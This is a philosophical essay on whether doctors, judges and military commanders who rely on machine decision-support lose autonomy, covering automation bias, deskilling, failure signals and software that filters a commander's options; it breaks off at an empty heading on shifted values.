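# Automation and Human Autonomy in Decision-Making: Whether Relying on Machine Recommendations Erodes Judgement

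## What autonomy in decision-making is, and where automation enters a decision

Doctors, judges, air-defence crews and many other people now make decisions with advice from machines. A *decision-support system* is a machine that gives alerts, rankings or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision and has the formal authority to reject its advice. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who use these systems continue to judge for themselves or keep only that formal authority.

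Suppose a hospital doctor receives an alert from software that rates a patient as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. Such alerts are ordinary; *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites the sepsis warning in the Epic software that hospitals use. The doctor reads and approves the recommendation in four seconds, then turns to the next patient. The recommendation was sound, and the patient recovers. Nobody pressed the doctor to agree, and she could have refused. Has she lost anything?

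The doctor may have lost nothing and simply used a good instrument, as she uses a thermometer. Or she may have lost the decision and only approved it. Which is true depends on what autonomy requires, and on facts about her that we can't learn from the four seconds she spent clicking.

### The conditions of autonomy

A person is autonomous when she governs her decisions by her own reasons and values. (Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs without supervision, but the philosophical sense applies only to persons.) Philosophers usually divide the requirements into two groups. The *competence condition* requires the abilities to reason, judge and revise one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) includes self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception under this condition. The *authenticity condition* requires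 that a person's values and motives be her own and not the product of distorting influence.

For the doctor, competence depends on whether she could have read the patient's chart and reached a judgement without the alert. Her authenticity depends on where her priorities came from. Suppose she prefers to treat early, even though this means giving some patients antibiotics they do not need. She may have come to that view by thinking about it, or absorbed it without noticing from the way the software ranks patients.

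The philosopher Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy differently, into authenticity and *agency*. Agency is being able to act on one's beliefs and values, which implies having meaningful options. She drew the distinction to clarify policy documents that all promise to protect autonomy but recommend unrelated measures. Officials who want to ban manipulation are worried about authenticity, while those who want humans to retain control over decisions are worried about agency.

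Agency is therefore broader than competence, since it also depends on circumstances outside the person. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than the software advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licences and even being prosecuted. Such a doctor may judge well, and on the basis of her own values, but still have no real option to act on her judgement.

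There is less agreement about where competence belongs in this scheme. Prunkl counted losing competence by routinely outsourcing tasks to AI among the threats to agency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), of which Prunkl was a lead writer, treats competence as a basis for both agency and authenticity. The later arrangement suits decision support better. A doctor who cannot assess a chart cannot tell whether a recommendation serves her values, and she cannot form a contrary view to act on.

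### Procedural and substantive accounts

On a *procedural account*, a decision is autonomous if the person formed it in the right way, whatever its content. Harry Frankfurt's version relies on people having desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that want. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he meant this as a theory of free will, and other writers adopted it as a theory of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view, which required people to identify with their desires, but had trouble with what "identify" meant. Even an addict can identify with a desire if that means admitting to having it, but if it means approving of the desire, nobody is autonomous about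 the traits they regret. Dworkin dropped the requirement and instead required, among other things, only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. A worse problem is that manipulation can also shape higher-order desires, so each level of endorsement needs a further level to justify it. John Christman responded that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect critically on how she came to have it. By this test, the doctor's habit of approving, formed over a hundred night shifts, is her own if she would look back and think it a sensible way to work, but not if its history would dismay her.

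Critics find this too permissive, and they often argue from Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses. She wears what her husband prefers, moves where his job takes him, and counts any interests she forms as less important than his. She is also content, so, as Andrea Westlund points out, she seems to pass Frankfurt's test. Philosophers who defend a *substantive account* add a requirement that she fails. Natalie Stoljar and others require substantive independence, meaning that a person forms her desires and plans free from external constraint, especially by other people. Milder versions require only certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* groups the seven conditions of Mackenzie's theory under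 the three axes of self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. Self-authorisation involves regarding oneself as entitled to decide and as answerable for the decision. The usual objection to all such requirements is that they tacitly assume a view of how people ought to live, so that only lives that fit this view count as autonomous. Defenders reply that a purely neutral procedure cannot explain why people value autonomy.

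If the doctor thinks "who am I to overrule it?" and is at peace with the thought, Frankfurt gives no reason to say her autonomy is impaired. On Mackenzie's account it already is, even though her medical skill is intact.

### Capacity and exercise, domain and life, decider and subject

Joel Feinberg distinguished the capacity to govern oneself from the actual condition of doing so. A doctor who skips a chart she could have read still has the capacity but does not exercise it on that occasion. Speed alone, however, is weak evidence that she has not exercised it. Marilyn Friedman, who defends a procedural account, holds that autonomous choice need not be highly deliberate and that the reflection behind it need not be conscious. An experienced physician may recognise sepsis at a glance, in which case her four-second decision is a real judgement.

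The distinction also separates the two harms that critics of automation most often allege. *Automation bias* is following a machine's cue, or relying on the absence of one, despite accessible evidence against doing so. The bias is weak if the person did not check that evidence, and strong if she saw it and followed the machine anyway. *Deskilling* is losing an ability through disuse, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Work on moral deskilling extends the idea to the ability to notice what matters morally and act on it. Even a highly skilled person can show automation bias, because it is a failure to exercise judgement in a particular case, whereas deskilling damages the capacity for judgement, and the damage may go unnoticed for as long as the machine keeps working.

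Autonomy also varies in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an addicted smoker, who is autonomous in general but cannot control this one activity. Diana Meyers similarly distinguishes autonomy in particular situations from autonomy over the large questions of a life, such as whether to have children or pursue a career. People who worry about decision support are usually concerned with what Buijsman and colleagues call domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within one area of skill. Few of them think that a sepsis alert threatens a doctor's control over her life as a whole.

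A loss confined to one domain may be harmless. Buijsman and colleagues imagine a programmer who gradually loses some of her ability to write code alone, but who produces better code with an AI assistant than she ever did without one. They see little to regret in this, and think it much more serious to lose autonomy in decision-making and control over one's values. The two kinds of loss overlap, since programmers make many decisions about what a program ought to do. The distinction is still useful, because giving up a task matters less when the person still governs the purpose it serves. Mental arithmetic is mostly a means to something else, whereas judging whether to treat a patient is close to the core purpose of a doctor's job.

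Buijsman and colleagues observe that research on AI and autonomy has tended to concentrate on the people affected by decisions, such as job candidates screened by an algorithm or prisoners seeking parole. The question of how automation affects judgement is about the people who make the decisions, and the two groups' interests can diverge. A parole judge who follows a risk score without thinking may have surrendered her own judgement, even if an accurate score frees the prisoner sooner. A judge can also think hard, ignore the score and keep a man in prison who should have been released.

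### Where a machine can act in a decision

A machine can take over some parts of a decision and leave the rest to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages, each of which can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. Here are the four stages for the sepsis alert.

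| Stage | What the machine does in the sepsis case |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects temperature, pulse and laboratory results |
| Analysing it | Combines the readings into an estimate of risk |
| Recommending or choosing | Proposes antibiotics |
| Acting | Starts the infusion |

The doctor's hospital has automated three of the four stages and left approval to her. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the choice of what to automate was important because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They proposed judging designs first by their effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

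Before them, Sheridan and William Verplank had ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. Many engineers still use it, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Critics object that a single scale fits only cases where more automation means less human control. The scale also does not show the stage at which the machine acts, which can matter as much for autonomy as the amount of automation. Software that only gathers and analyses information formally leaves the choice to a person, but if it ranks a patient so low that the doctor never looks at his chart, she makes no decision about him.

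Military and engineering writers use a separate vocabulary for the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the machine's output takes effect only if a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself, but a person can intervene. With the human *off the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. For example, an air-defence battery tracking an incoming object would hold fire until an officer approved in the first arrangement. In the second, it would fire unless she stopped it in time. In the third, she would learn of the launch afterwards.

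All three terms describe who has the power to start or stop an action, but not how they use it. The doctor in the example is in the loop, and so is a colleague who approves every alert while looking at another screen. The officer on the loop may be watching the track intently and understand the situation better than either of them, but she may not have time to act on her judgement.

### Error and loss of autonomy

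Critics of decision support often claim both that automation causes errors and that it reduces its users' autonomy. Either claim can be true without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists require any theory of autonomy to distinguish self-rule from right-rule, since people can govern themselves badly.

Suppose the doctor opens the chart, examines the patient, considers two other explanations for the fever and then agrees with the alert. But someone had mislabelled the blood sample, and she treats the patient for an infection that isn't there. The machine contributed to this error, since without the alert she might have waited. But she weighed the evidence and acted on her own reasons, and a mistaken colleague could have misled her in the same way.

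Now suppose that her colleague approves every alert for a year without opening a chart. The software is very accurate, the patients do well, and an audit finds fewer mistakes than the year before. If a patient's family asks why she chose this treatment, she can reply only that the system recommended it. There is a good case that she has stopped deciding, even though her results are good. She could defend herself if she had studied the software's record beforehand and concluded that it outperforms her. She would then have her own reasons for the policy of approving alerts, though not for each approval. That would be *delegation*, which means handing over a decision while remaining answerable for it. She has no such defence if she drifted into the habit, but the audit results would be the same in either case.

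Error and autonomy are partly connected. Some philosophers make correctness part of autonomy. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes an approach on which an autonomous person must be able to revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. On that approach, a person whose values stay flawed may for that reason lack autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues make a more modest connection through the competence condition. A decider who cannot tell when the machine is failing cannot tell when her decisions advance her own values, and to that extent she governs those decisions less. Repeated errors of a certain kind are therefore evidence of lost competence, but only indirect evidence, because people also err for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

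Autonomy is hard to measure more directly. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of it for human interaction with AI and face practical obstacles in assessing it. Prunkl uses Christman's test to argue that researchers cannot establish whether a system manipulates users just from watching what they do. On this view, researchers also have to find out whether users endorse their decisions once they have had a chance to reflect. Errors are easy to count, but the count does not show how much judgement a person exercised. Two doctors who approve the same wrong recommendation each add one error, even if one spent ten minutes on the chart and the other never opened it.

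## Arguments that deferring to a machine undermines autonomy

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a doctor compromises her autonomy when she sees that a machine's recommendation does not fit the patient's chart but approves it anyway, because she has put the machine's judgement above her own. They use psychological research to identify what goes wrong in such cases, then give three arguments that it interferes with self-government.

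### Two explanations of automation bias

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, saw automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's cue instead of looking for information themselves. A pilot may follow an automated checklist and shut down a healthy engine, even though the instruments show that the fire is in the other one. He may also let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. He can make either mistake without having a high opinion of the machine, because people tend to spend as little mental effort on decisions as they can, and following a cue takes less effort than checking it.

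Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey instead traced the bias to *overtrust*, or more trust in a system than its reliability warrants. Overtrust can come from good experience with a system or just from its reputation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which, before starting, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one.

The shortcut and overtrust explanations can both be right about different people. In early work by Skitka's group, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted that people would follow a computer despite contrary information in plain sight. A later study by the group found only a weak link. The group explained that attention and effort matter more than beliefs about computers when information is hard to get. The shortcut therefore fits weak automation bias, in which people never look at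 the contrary evidence. Overtrust can also explain strong automation bias, in which people look at the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

### Negligence and deference

Either form of the bias requires that the contrary evidence was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean that someone with the expertise for the role could have recognised the evidence as contradictory if she had thought as well as she could. So they would not call a doctor biased for missing a laboratory result buried under forty screens on a shift with an impossible workload.

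Some regard weak automation bias as negligence when the stakes are high. A doctor who accepts a machine's recommendation without opening the patient's chart intends no harm, but her role obliges her to check, and she could have known better. This is a failure of care, but careless people can still govern themselves, so showing that autonomy is at risk requires a further argument.

Carelessness cannot explain strong bias in the same way, because the doctor has seen the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues explain it as *epistemic deference*, which means treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own because of whose judgement it is. They do not think that such deference is always wrong. If a system far outperforms people at a task that people cannot check, deferring to it may be the rational choice. They object to it when the person had assessed the cue as wrong, or could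 have done so from what she had seen. (They also argue that it breaches a duty to exercise human judgement in grave matters, which is a separate complaint.)

Their definition of strong bias is too broad for this explanation. It includes anyone who attended to the contrary evidence, whether she merely registered it or weighed it and reached her own verdict. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who follow wrong cues give the machine too much weight or look at the contrary reading without taking it in. A tired nurse whose eyes pass over an abnormal pulse rate makes a mistake much closer to negligence, because she has not deferred to anything.

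### Whether deferring when unsure is a bias

Jovchevski and colleagues give as an example of strong bias an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists replaced their correct estimates with an AI system's wrong ones. An anonymous reviewer of their paper objected that the experiment did not control for the pathologists' confidence. A pathologist who is unsure of her estimate, and who has seen the system do well, may be rational to adopt its figure. If bias is a departure from some standard of good reasoning, she is then not biased. Only people who follow the machine while sure that it is wrong would count as biased, and a sceptic can doubt that there are any.

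The paper replies that confidence has no bearing on whether trust is well calibrated. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which a user's opinion of herself does not change. The paper judges calibration by results, so it concludes that pathologists who changed right answers to wrong ones had trusted the system too much.

This may be right about trust, but it does not settle whether the pathologist was rational to rely on the system. That depends on how reliable the system is compared with her, and her confidence is evidence of her reliability if she is a fair judge of herself. Results in individual cases are also a poor guide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts the correct judgements people abandon for wrong advice. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 times in 100,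 a doctor does so 80 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If she adopts its answer whenever they disagree, in 100 cases she will correct 19 of her mistakes and abandon 4 correct answers. The measure would count those 4 as automation bias, although deferring to the system has raised her accuracy from 80 to 95 percent.

Jovchevski and colleagues also reply with the example of a loan officer assessing a small business whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. The officer judges the applicant likely to be creditworthy, but rates his confidence at only 2 out of 4. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, but he follows it because it has generally been accurate in his experience. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if his decision turns out to be wrong, we would be justified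 in calling it biased, even though he was unsure of his own judgement.

The example does show that being unsure is not enough to make deference rational, but it depends on what the officer knows about the data. That knowledge gives him a specific reason to doubt the system about applicants like this one, and the system's general accuracy does not remove that doubt. Without it, he would just be an unsure man following a system with a good record, and it is hard to say what he would have done wrong. The outcome should not affect how we judge his reasoning, which is just as bad if he rejects the applicant and the applicant then defaults on a loan from another lender.

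So the reply shows that some unsure people have strong bias, but not that every unsure person who follows a machine against contrary evidence has it. Such a person shows strong bias only if the evidence outweighs the system's record or gives her a reason to distrust the system in this kind of case. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly makes human users responsible for noticing evidence that an AI is mistaken or is operating outside its domain. At least a few confident people probably have strong bias too, despite the sceptic's doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which some participants followed AI advice against their own firm assessment.

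### Acting against one's own judgement

The three arguments about autonomy concern whether a person who acts with strong bias governs that particular act. One relies on a procedural account of autonomy and the case of an experienced radiologist. A decision-support system has classified a lung nodule as benign, which would mean discharging the patient without follow-up. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiculated (spiky) edges and knows the patient has a significant history of smoking. Both are well-established warning signs, and he is confident of this. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign. He discharges the patient anyway, because he believes the system is more authoritative than he is.

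Jovchevski and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A person acts autonomously only if manifestly inconsistent beliefs or desires do not guide her action. The condition is John Christman's, and "manifestly" means that she could easily bring the beliefs to mind and see that they conflict. Complete consistency would be too much to ask of anyone.
2. The radiologist's belief about the nodule implies that he should not discharge the patient.
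3. He discharges the patient, so his action conflicts with a belief he plainly holds.
4. His action is therefore not autonomous.

The paper accepts that this applies only to people who are confident in their own reading. An undecided radiologist who trusts the system more than himself can follow it without conflict, since his own deliberation leads him to do so.

But even the confident radiologist may be consistent. His belief that the nodule is probably not benign could be based on the scan and the smoking history alone, or it could also take account of the system's label. Suppose that the scan and the history lead him to put the chance of cancer at 60 percent, and that the system wrongly labels 5 percent of cancerous nodules benign and correctly labels 90 percent of harmless ones benign. If those rates hold for nodules like this one, a benign label lowers the chance of cancer to about 8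 percent under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. He can then believe both that the scan looks like cancer and that the patient probably does not have it. A cautious doctor would still order a follow-up scan for an 8 percent risk of cancer, so the discharge would be a bad decision, but the fault would be in how he weighed the risk rather than in any conflict between his beliefs.

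Alternatively, he may still think, all things considered, that the patient probably has cancer. In that case he acts against his better judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will or *akrasia*. They disagree about whether it is compatible with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) argues that a weak-willed person still authorises what she does, although she governs herself less thoroughly than someone with a strong will. *Emotions, Reasons, and Autonomy* reaches a similar conclusion because akratic acts can be free and free acts plausibly require autonomy. If this is right, the radiologist is less autonomous in this act than he might have been, but he is still autonomous.

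A person who believed the system was the better judge would normally change his mind about the nodule. If he keeps his opinion and acts against it, he may be afraid of being blamed for overriding the system, or too tired to question its recommendation. Neither is overtrust, so the argument is strongest for people who don't fit the paper's own explanation of strong bias very well.

### Trust that does not respond to evidence

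For people who are unsure of themselves, Jovchevski and colleagues have another procedural argument. Besides the capacity to question one's desires, Gerald Dworkin required the ability to change them if one wants to. Beliefs are different, since people cannot change them at will and ought to change them to fit the facts. The authors therefore take autonomy in one's beliefs to require a capacity to revise them when the evidence calls for it, and they apply this to trust:

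1. An operator's trust in a system rests largely on his beliefs about how often its cues have been right.
2. Evidence that its cues are wrong should therefore weaken his trust.
3. If the evidence mounts up and his trust does not change, there is reason to doubt that he is adequately exercising his capacity to revise beliefs.
4. To that extent his trust is not autonomous, and neither is the deference that comes from it.

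A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper objected that a single mistake is a poor reason to lose trust in a system. A radiologist can think the system is wrong about one nodule and still reasonably believe it is more reliable than he is, since any probabilistic system will sometimes be wrong. The revised paper accepts this objection and limits its argument to people who keep deferring as errors accumulate. It claims that this becomes difficult to justify beyond some threshold, but does not specify the threshold.

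An operator cannot use a fixed number of errors to decide when to trust a system less. If a radiologist expects a system to be wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and finds 5 errors in 250, it is working as he expected and he has no reason to trust it less. But if all five errors involved spiculated nodules, he has good reason to stop trusting it about those. His trust should change when the system performs differently from how he expected, and he can only notice this if he finds out how his cases ended. Discharged patients may go to another hospital, and a missed cancer may take years to show, so he may keep trusting the system because he never hears about its errors, not because he ignores them.

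There is some evidence that people's trust in a machine does not always reflect the errors they know it has made. Participants in research by Dzindolet and colleagues trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might err, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Such an explanation can justify trusting the system when the cause of its errors is absent, but it does not justify ignoring that the system is performing worse than the person using it.

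How much an operator's trust in a machine matters for autonomy depends on which procedural theory one accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which an autonomous person can change her mind when she discovers good reason to. Strict coherentist theories require only that a person's motives fit her own point of view. The same entry uses Othello to raise a doubt about theories that require people to respond to the reasons they have. Even if Othello had been too jealous to respond to any evidence of Desdemona's innocence, killing her would still have been his own act. Likewise, the decisions of an operator too impressed by a machine to notice its failures would still be his own. But Othello is not a model of self-government, and the entry distinguishes the minimum that makes people accountable from the ideal. The argument about trust is more convincing as a claim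 that the operator falls short of the ideal.

The argument also applies to people who never defer. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. A doctor who overrides every alert even though the alerts keep proving right is as unresponsive to evidence as a colleague who approves them all. The argument does not count against a doctor who delegates to a system and keeps checking that its record is good.

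### The sense of being entitled to decide

The remaining argument relies on a substantive account of autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie's, and applies even if the operator's beliefs are consistent. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that workplaces that rely on decision support can weaken people's sense of their own authority, so that a person who defers against the evidence may no longer see herself as entitled to decide. If she doesn't see herself that way, her act is not autonomous.

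They describe several causes. Machines have a reputation for objectivity. Dijkstra and colleagues found in 1998 that 84 students rated advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought it came from a person, although the reasoning was identical. Employers may also demand extensive justification from anyone who departs from a recommendation, so disagreeing becomes burdensome and staff come to treat it as exceptional. People who seldom judge cases by themselves may lose confidence in their ability to do so. Machines also often perform better on routine work, which encourages people to rely on them even in cases that call for human judgement. Because the workplace produces this attitude, the authors blame the way it distributes authority as well as the individual who defers.

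Some of these pressures can make people defer without changing how they see themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which courts use to predict future behaviour. Many respondents did not think the tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues set such cases aside because they attribute them to institutional incentives rather than automation bias. A judge in this position may use the score to protect her career without doubting that she is entitled to decide. The same incentives would support a conclusion about automation bias only if people who live with them eventually came to believe that they had no standing to disagree. This psychological claim is plausible, but the paper cites no study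 of operators who changed in this way.

Another difficulty is that people who doubt their own ability are sometimes right. A radiologist might trust the system's readings over her own because she knows from her record that she misses one cancerous nodule in five, while the system misses one in twenty. Anderson and Lux (2004), in *Knowing Your Own Strength*, argue that autonomy requires accurate self-assessment, which would make her modesty part of her autonomy. In *Accurate Self-Assessment, Autonomous Ignorance, and the Appreciation of Disability* (2004), a reply to their critics, they add that a person's autonomy is impaired when she cannot appreciate whether she has the capacities her task requires. By this standard, the problem lies with an overconfident colleague who misses just as many nodules but overrides the system whenever he disagrees with it.

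Chadwick (2004), in *The Right Not to Know*, suggests that requiring people to have an accurate view of themselves may be helpful in psychiatry and cases of brain dysfunction, but is less valuable in a general account of autonomy. Even if she is right that people can be autonomous without such a view, it does not follow that having one makes them less autonomous. Substantive accounts also don't have to treat modesty as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod requires *justified* self-trust, which people lack if they either overestimate or underestimate their competence.

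The modest radiologist has also conceded less than the argument implies. She thinks the system is better at reading nodules, but that is a belief about the facts, and she need not think the system is entitled to decide what happens to the patient. Similarly, a patient who takes a surgeon's advice accepts that the surgeon knows more about surgery, but she still decides whether to have the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that anyone who forms an intention must treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if it is only the judgement that she should follow someone else's advice. A person can defer about the facts for years without giving up her authority over the decision, although Jovchevski and colleagues treat such deference as a sign that she has stopped seeing herself as having that authority.

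The argument is much stronger when the person's low opinion of herself is false, or when it has spread from one task to her whole role. The philosopher Paul Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a psychological illness. She trusts him, and the scientific establishment supports his view, so she comes to believe she is incompetent. Benson argues that she lacks autonomy because she has lost her sense of her own worth, even though her ability to reason is intact. An operator could be in a similar position if everyone at work treated the machine's outputs as objective and her disagreements as errors, even when she was right.

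The operator who has lost her sense of standing and the modest radiologist may look the same from the outside, since both defer. Andrea Westlund's theory of autonomy suggests asking them why. Westlund holds that an autonomous person is disposed to answer to outside critics for the commitments that guide her actions. The modest radiologist can explain why she trusted the system about this nodule and what would make her stop, while the operator may only be able to repeat what the system recommended. But this test can miss people who have thoroughly absorbed the views around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who has embraced oppressive norms may be able to answer for her conduct in terms of those norms. Likewise, an operator whose employer has taught her that the system is objective can sincerely give that as her reason.

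## Arguments that systems shape a decision before the person makes it

A person can lose some control over a decision to a machine even if she never puts its judgement above her own. She may have no way to tell when to doubt its output, or she may see only the options it has selected. Over time, its recommendations may also change what she cares about. Even if she deliberates carefully, the machine may have largely shaped her decision before she starts.

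### Missing failure signals

Buijsman and colleagues start from Martin Heidegger's account of how people use tools. A carpenter who is hammering well thinks about the nail, not the hammer. If the hammer's head comes loose, he notices the hammer again and stops to examine it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that skilled use of any tool depends on switching at the right time from relying on it to examining it.

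A feeling of doubt usually prompts the switch, as when a doctor slows down over a case that seems wrong. This feeling is part of *metacognition*, the set of abilities people use to monitor and control their own thinking. When people use a tool, their doubt depends on *failure signals*, which are signs that the tool may be wrong in the case at hand. Without these signals, users carry on fluently when they ought to stop and check, so Buijsman and colleagues count the loss of the signals as a loss of competence.

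Although an MRI scanner is complicated, radiologists learn to recognise its common faults. If a patient stops holding his breath during a scan, the radiologist pauses because she knows the image will be inaccurate. AI systems also fail in patterns, but their users can seldom tell when one of these patterns is affecting a particular case. The systems are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they often depend on features that only happened to accompany the right answer, as when image-recognition software mistakes other bright yellow objects for bananas. A doctor may know about both problems and still be unable to tell whether either applies to her patient. She cannot depend on the system's confidence ratings either, because tiny changes to an input can produce wildly wrong outputs with high ratings.

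A doctor who knows only a system's overall accuracy has a poor guide to when she should check it. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of patients. Of every 1,000 patients, 950 are ordinary cases, and it gets 98 percent of them right. The other 50 have an unusual condition, and it gets only 40 percent of those right. It makes 19 errors on the ordinary patients and 30 on the unusual ones. A doctor with time to check 50 charts would catch 30 errors if something marked out the unusual patients, but only 2 or 3 if she had to pick charts at random. Her skill and her willingness to overrule the system are the same in both cases. She misses the other errors because she has no time to reach the evidence against them, not because of automation bias.

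Still, many ordinary instruments give no sign of when they are wrong. A false positive on a blood test looks the same as a true one, yet few people would say that blood tests reduce a doctor's autonomy. The difference may be that she knows what the test measures and which conditions disturb it. If so, she needs to understand when a tool goes wrong, and a signal in each case is only one way to achieve that. The problem also occurs outside AI. Buijsman and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots did not know what was failing in the aircraft or how to correct it. People recognised that as a serious design error, and designers of AI systems could respond to the same problem by adding warnings about unusual inputs.

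A user may also have grounds for doubt that are independent of the machine. A doctor who opens a chart and finds a normal pulse and no fever has reason enough to question a sepsis alert. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, argues that human oversight is plausible if people have independent inputs, but may be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. The argument from failure signals is therefore most convincing for someone like a radar operator who sees an aircraft only as a symbol that the system has already labelled hostile.

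### Filtered options

Suppose a commander has eight hours to reopen a road to a surrounded unit. Planning software generates ten *courses of action*, the military term for candidate plans. It estimates how long each plan would take and how many civilians the plan would kill, ranks the plans by speed and displays the top three.

| Rank by speed | Hours needed | Expected civilian deaths | Shown to the commander |
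|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.5 | 12 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 5 to 8 | 3 to 8 | No |

The commander cares a great deal about civilians. He compares the three plans, questions his intelligence officer about the estimates, and chooses the second plan over the first even though it takes half an hour longer. His reasoning is faultless, but he would have chosen the fifth plan if he had seen it, since it would spare eight more people and still leave four hours. Whoever set the software to rank by speed and to show three plans decided for him, perhaps without realising it, that saving ninety minutes was worth eight lives.

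A procedural account of autonomy does not easily explain what is wrong here, because the commander formed his decision in the right way from the options he knew about. He is still competent, and his values are his own. But he has lost agency, in the sense of having meaningful options to act on, because he cannot choose a plan he does not know exists.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this is a different problem from automation bias. A biased commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the commander never sees the alternatives, and in the worst case can only approve or reject a single target. Training commanders to be sceptical of recommendations helps with the bias, but does much less for someone who has nothing to compare a recommendation with.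 Talbert blames institutions more than software. In the example, an army that judged its officers by their speed would probably have wanted plans ranked by speed.

Talbert's opinion essay describes an episode from a training exercise, offered as an illustration rather than proof. An AI system was monitoring surveillance feeds from a hotel when a role-player left by a side exit with lowered head and a simple disguise. The system did not recognise the person, so it gave that feed a low priority and promoted others. An analyst rewound the footage only after a different sensor suggested that the person had gone, and then spotted the role-player by an uneven gait. The episode shows why independent inputs matter, since nothing in the promoted feeds would have led the analyst back to the right one.

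The Stanford essay takes the worry further. It discusses *choice architecture*, the way someone selects and arranges the options that another person will choose from. A system that controls the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they would not have made independently, often without their awareness. The essay concludes that "losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself". This is too strong for the commander, who lost control over which plans he considered but reasoned well and on his own about the ones he had.

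The wording of an option can affect a decision even if the list of options is complete. A plan that "spares 191 of 200 residents" may look better than one that "kills nine", although they are the same plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, warns that decision-support systems may undermine careful judgement through such framing effects.

A machine could also widen the range of options. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that armed forces use AI as an *option generator*, which would offer people several courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks and leave the decision to them. Soldiers under stress often suffer from tunnel vision, or believe they have only two choices when there are more. A wider set of plans would counteract both. French and Lindsay insist that the system never present only one option,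 because a lone recommendation takes on the authority they want humans to keep.

In a US Air Force trial reported by Breaking Defense (2025), human staff devised three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the AI plans were viable. In a later trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best systems' plans were viable, against 48 percent of the human plans. The 97 percent figure covers only the best systems, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans did.

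Several viable plans may still all involve the same trade-offs. The commander in the example already had three options, so French and Lindsay's rule against single recommendations would not have helped him. He needed plans with different trade-offs, such as the fastest, the one that endangers the fewest civilians and the one that risks the fewest soldiers.

Showing the commander every plan would not work either. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the earlier trial, two companies' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. With about 300 plans per problem from each system, a person or a program has to discard most of them before a commander can compare the rest. French and Lindsay would leave the interpretation of law and ethics to people, but they accept that programmers must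 decide how a system balances tactical, operational and strategic objectives. That balance affects which plans people get to consider.

### Shifted values

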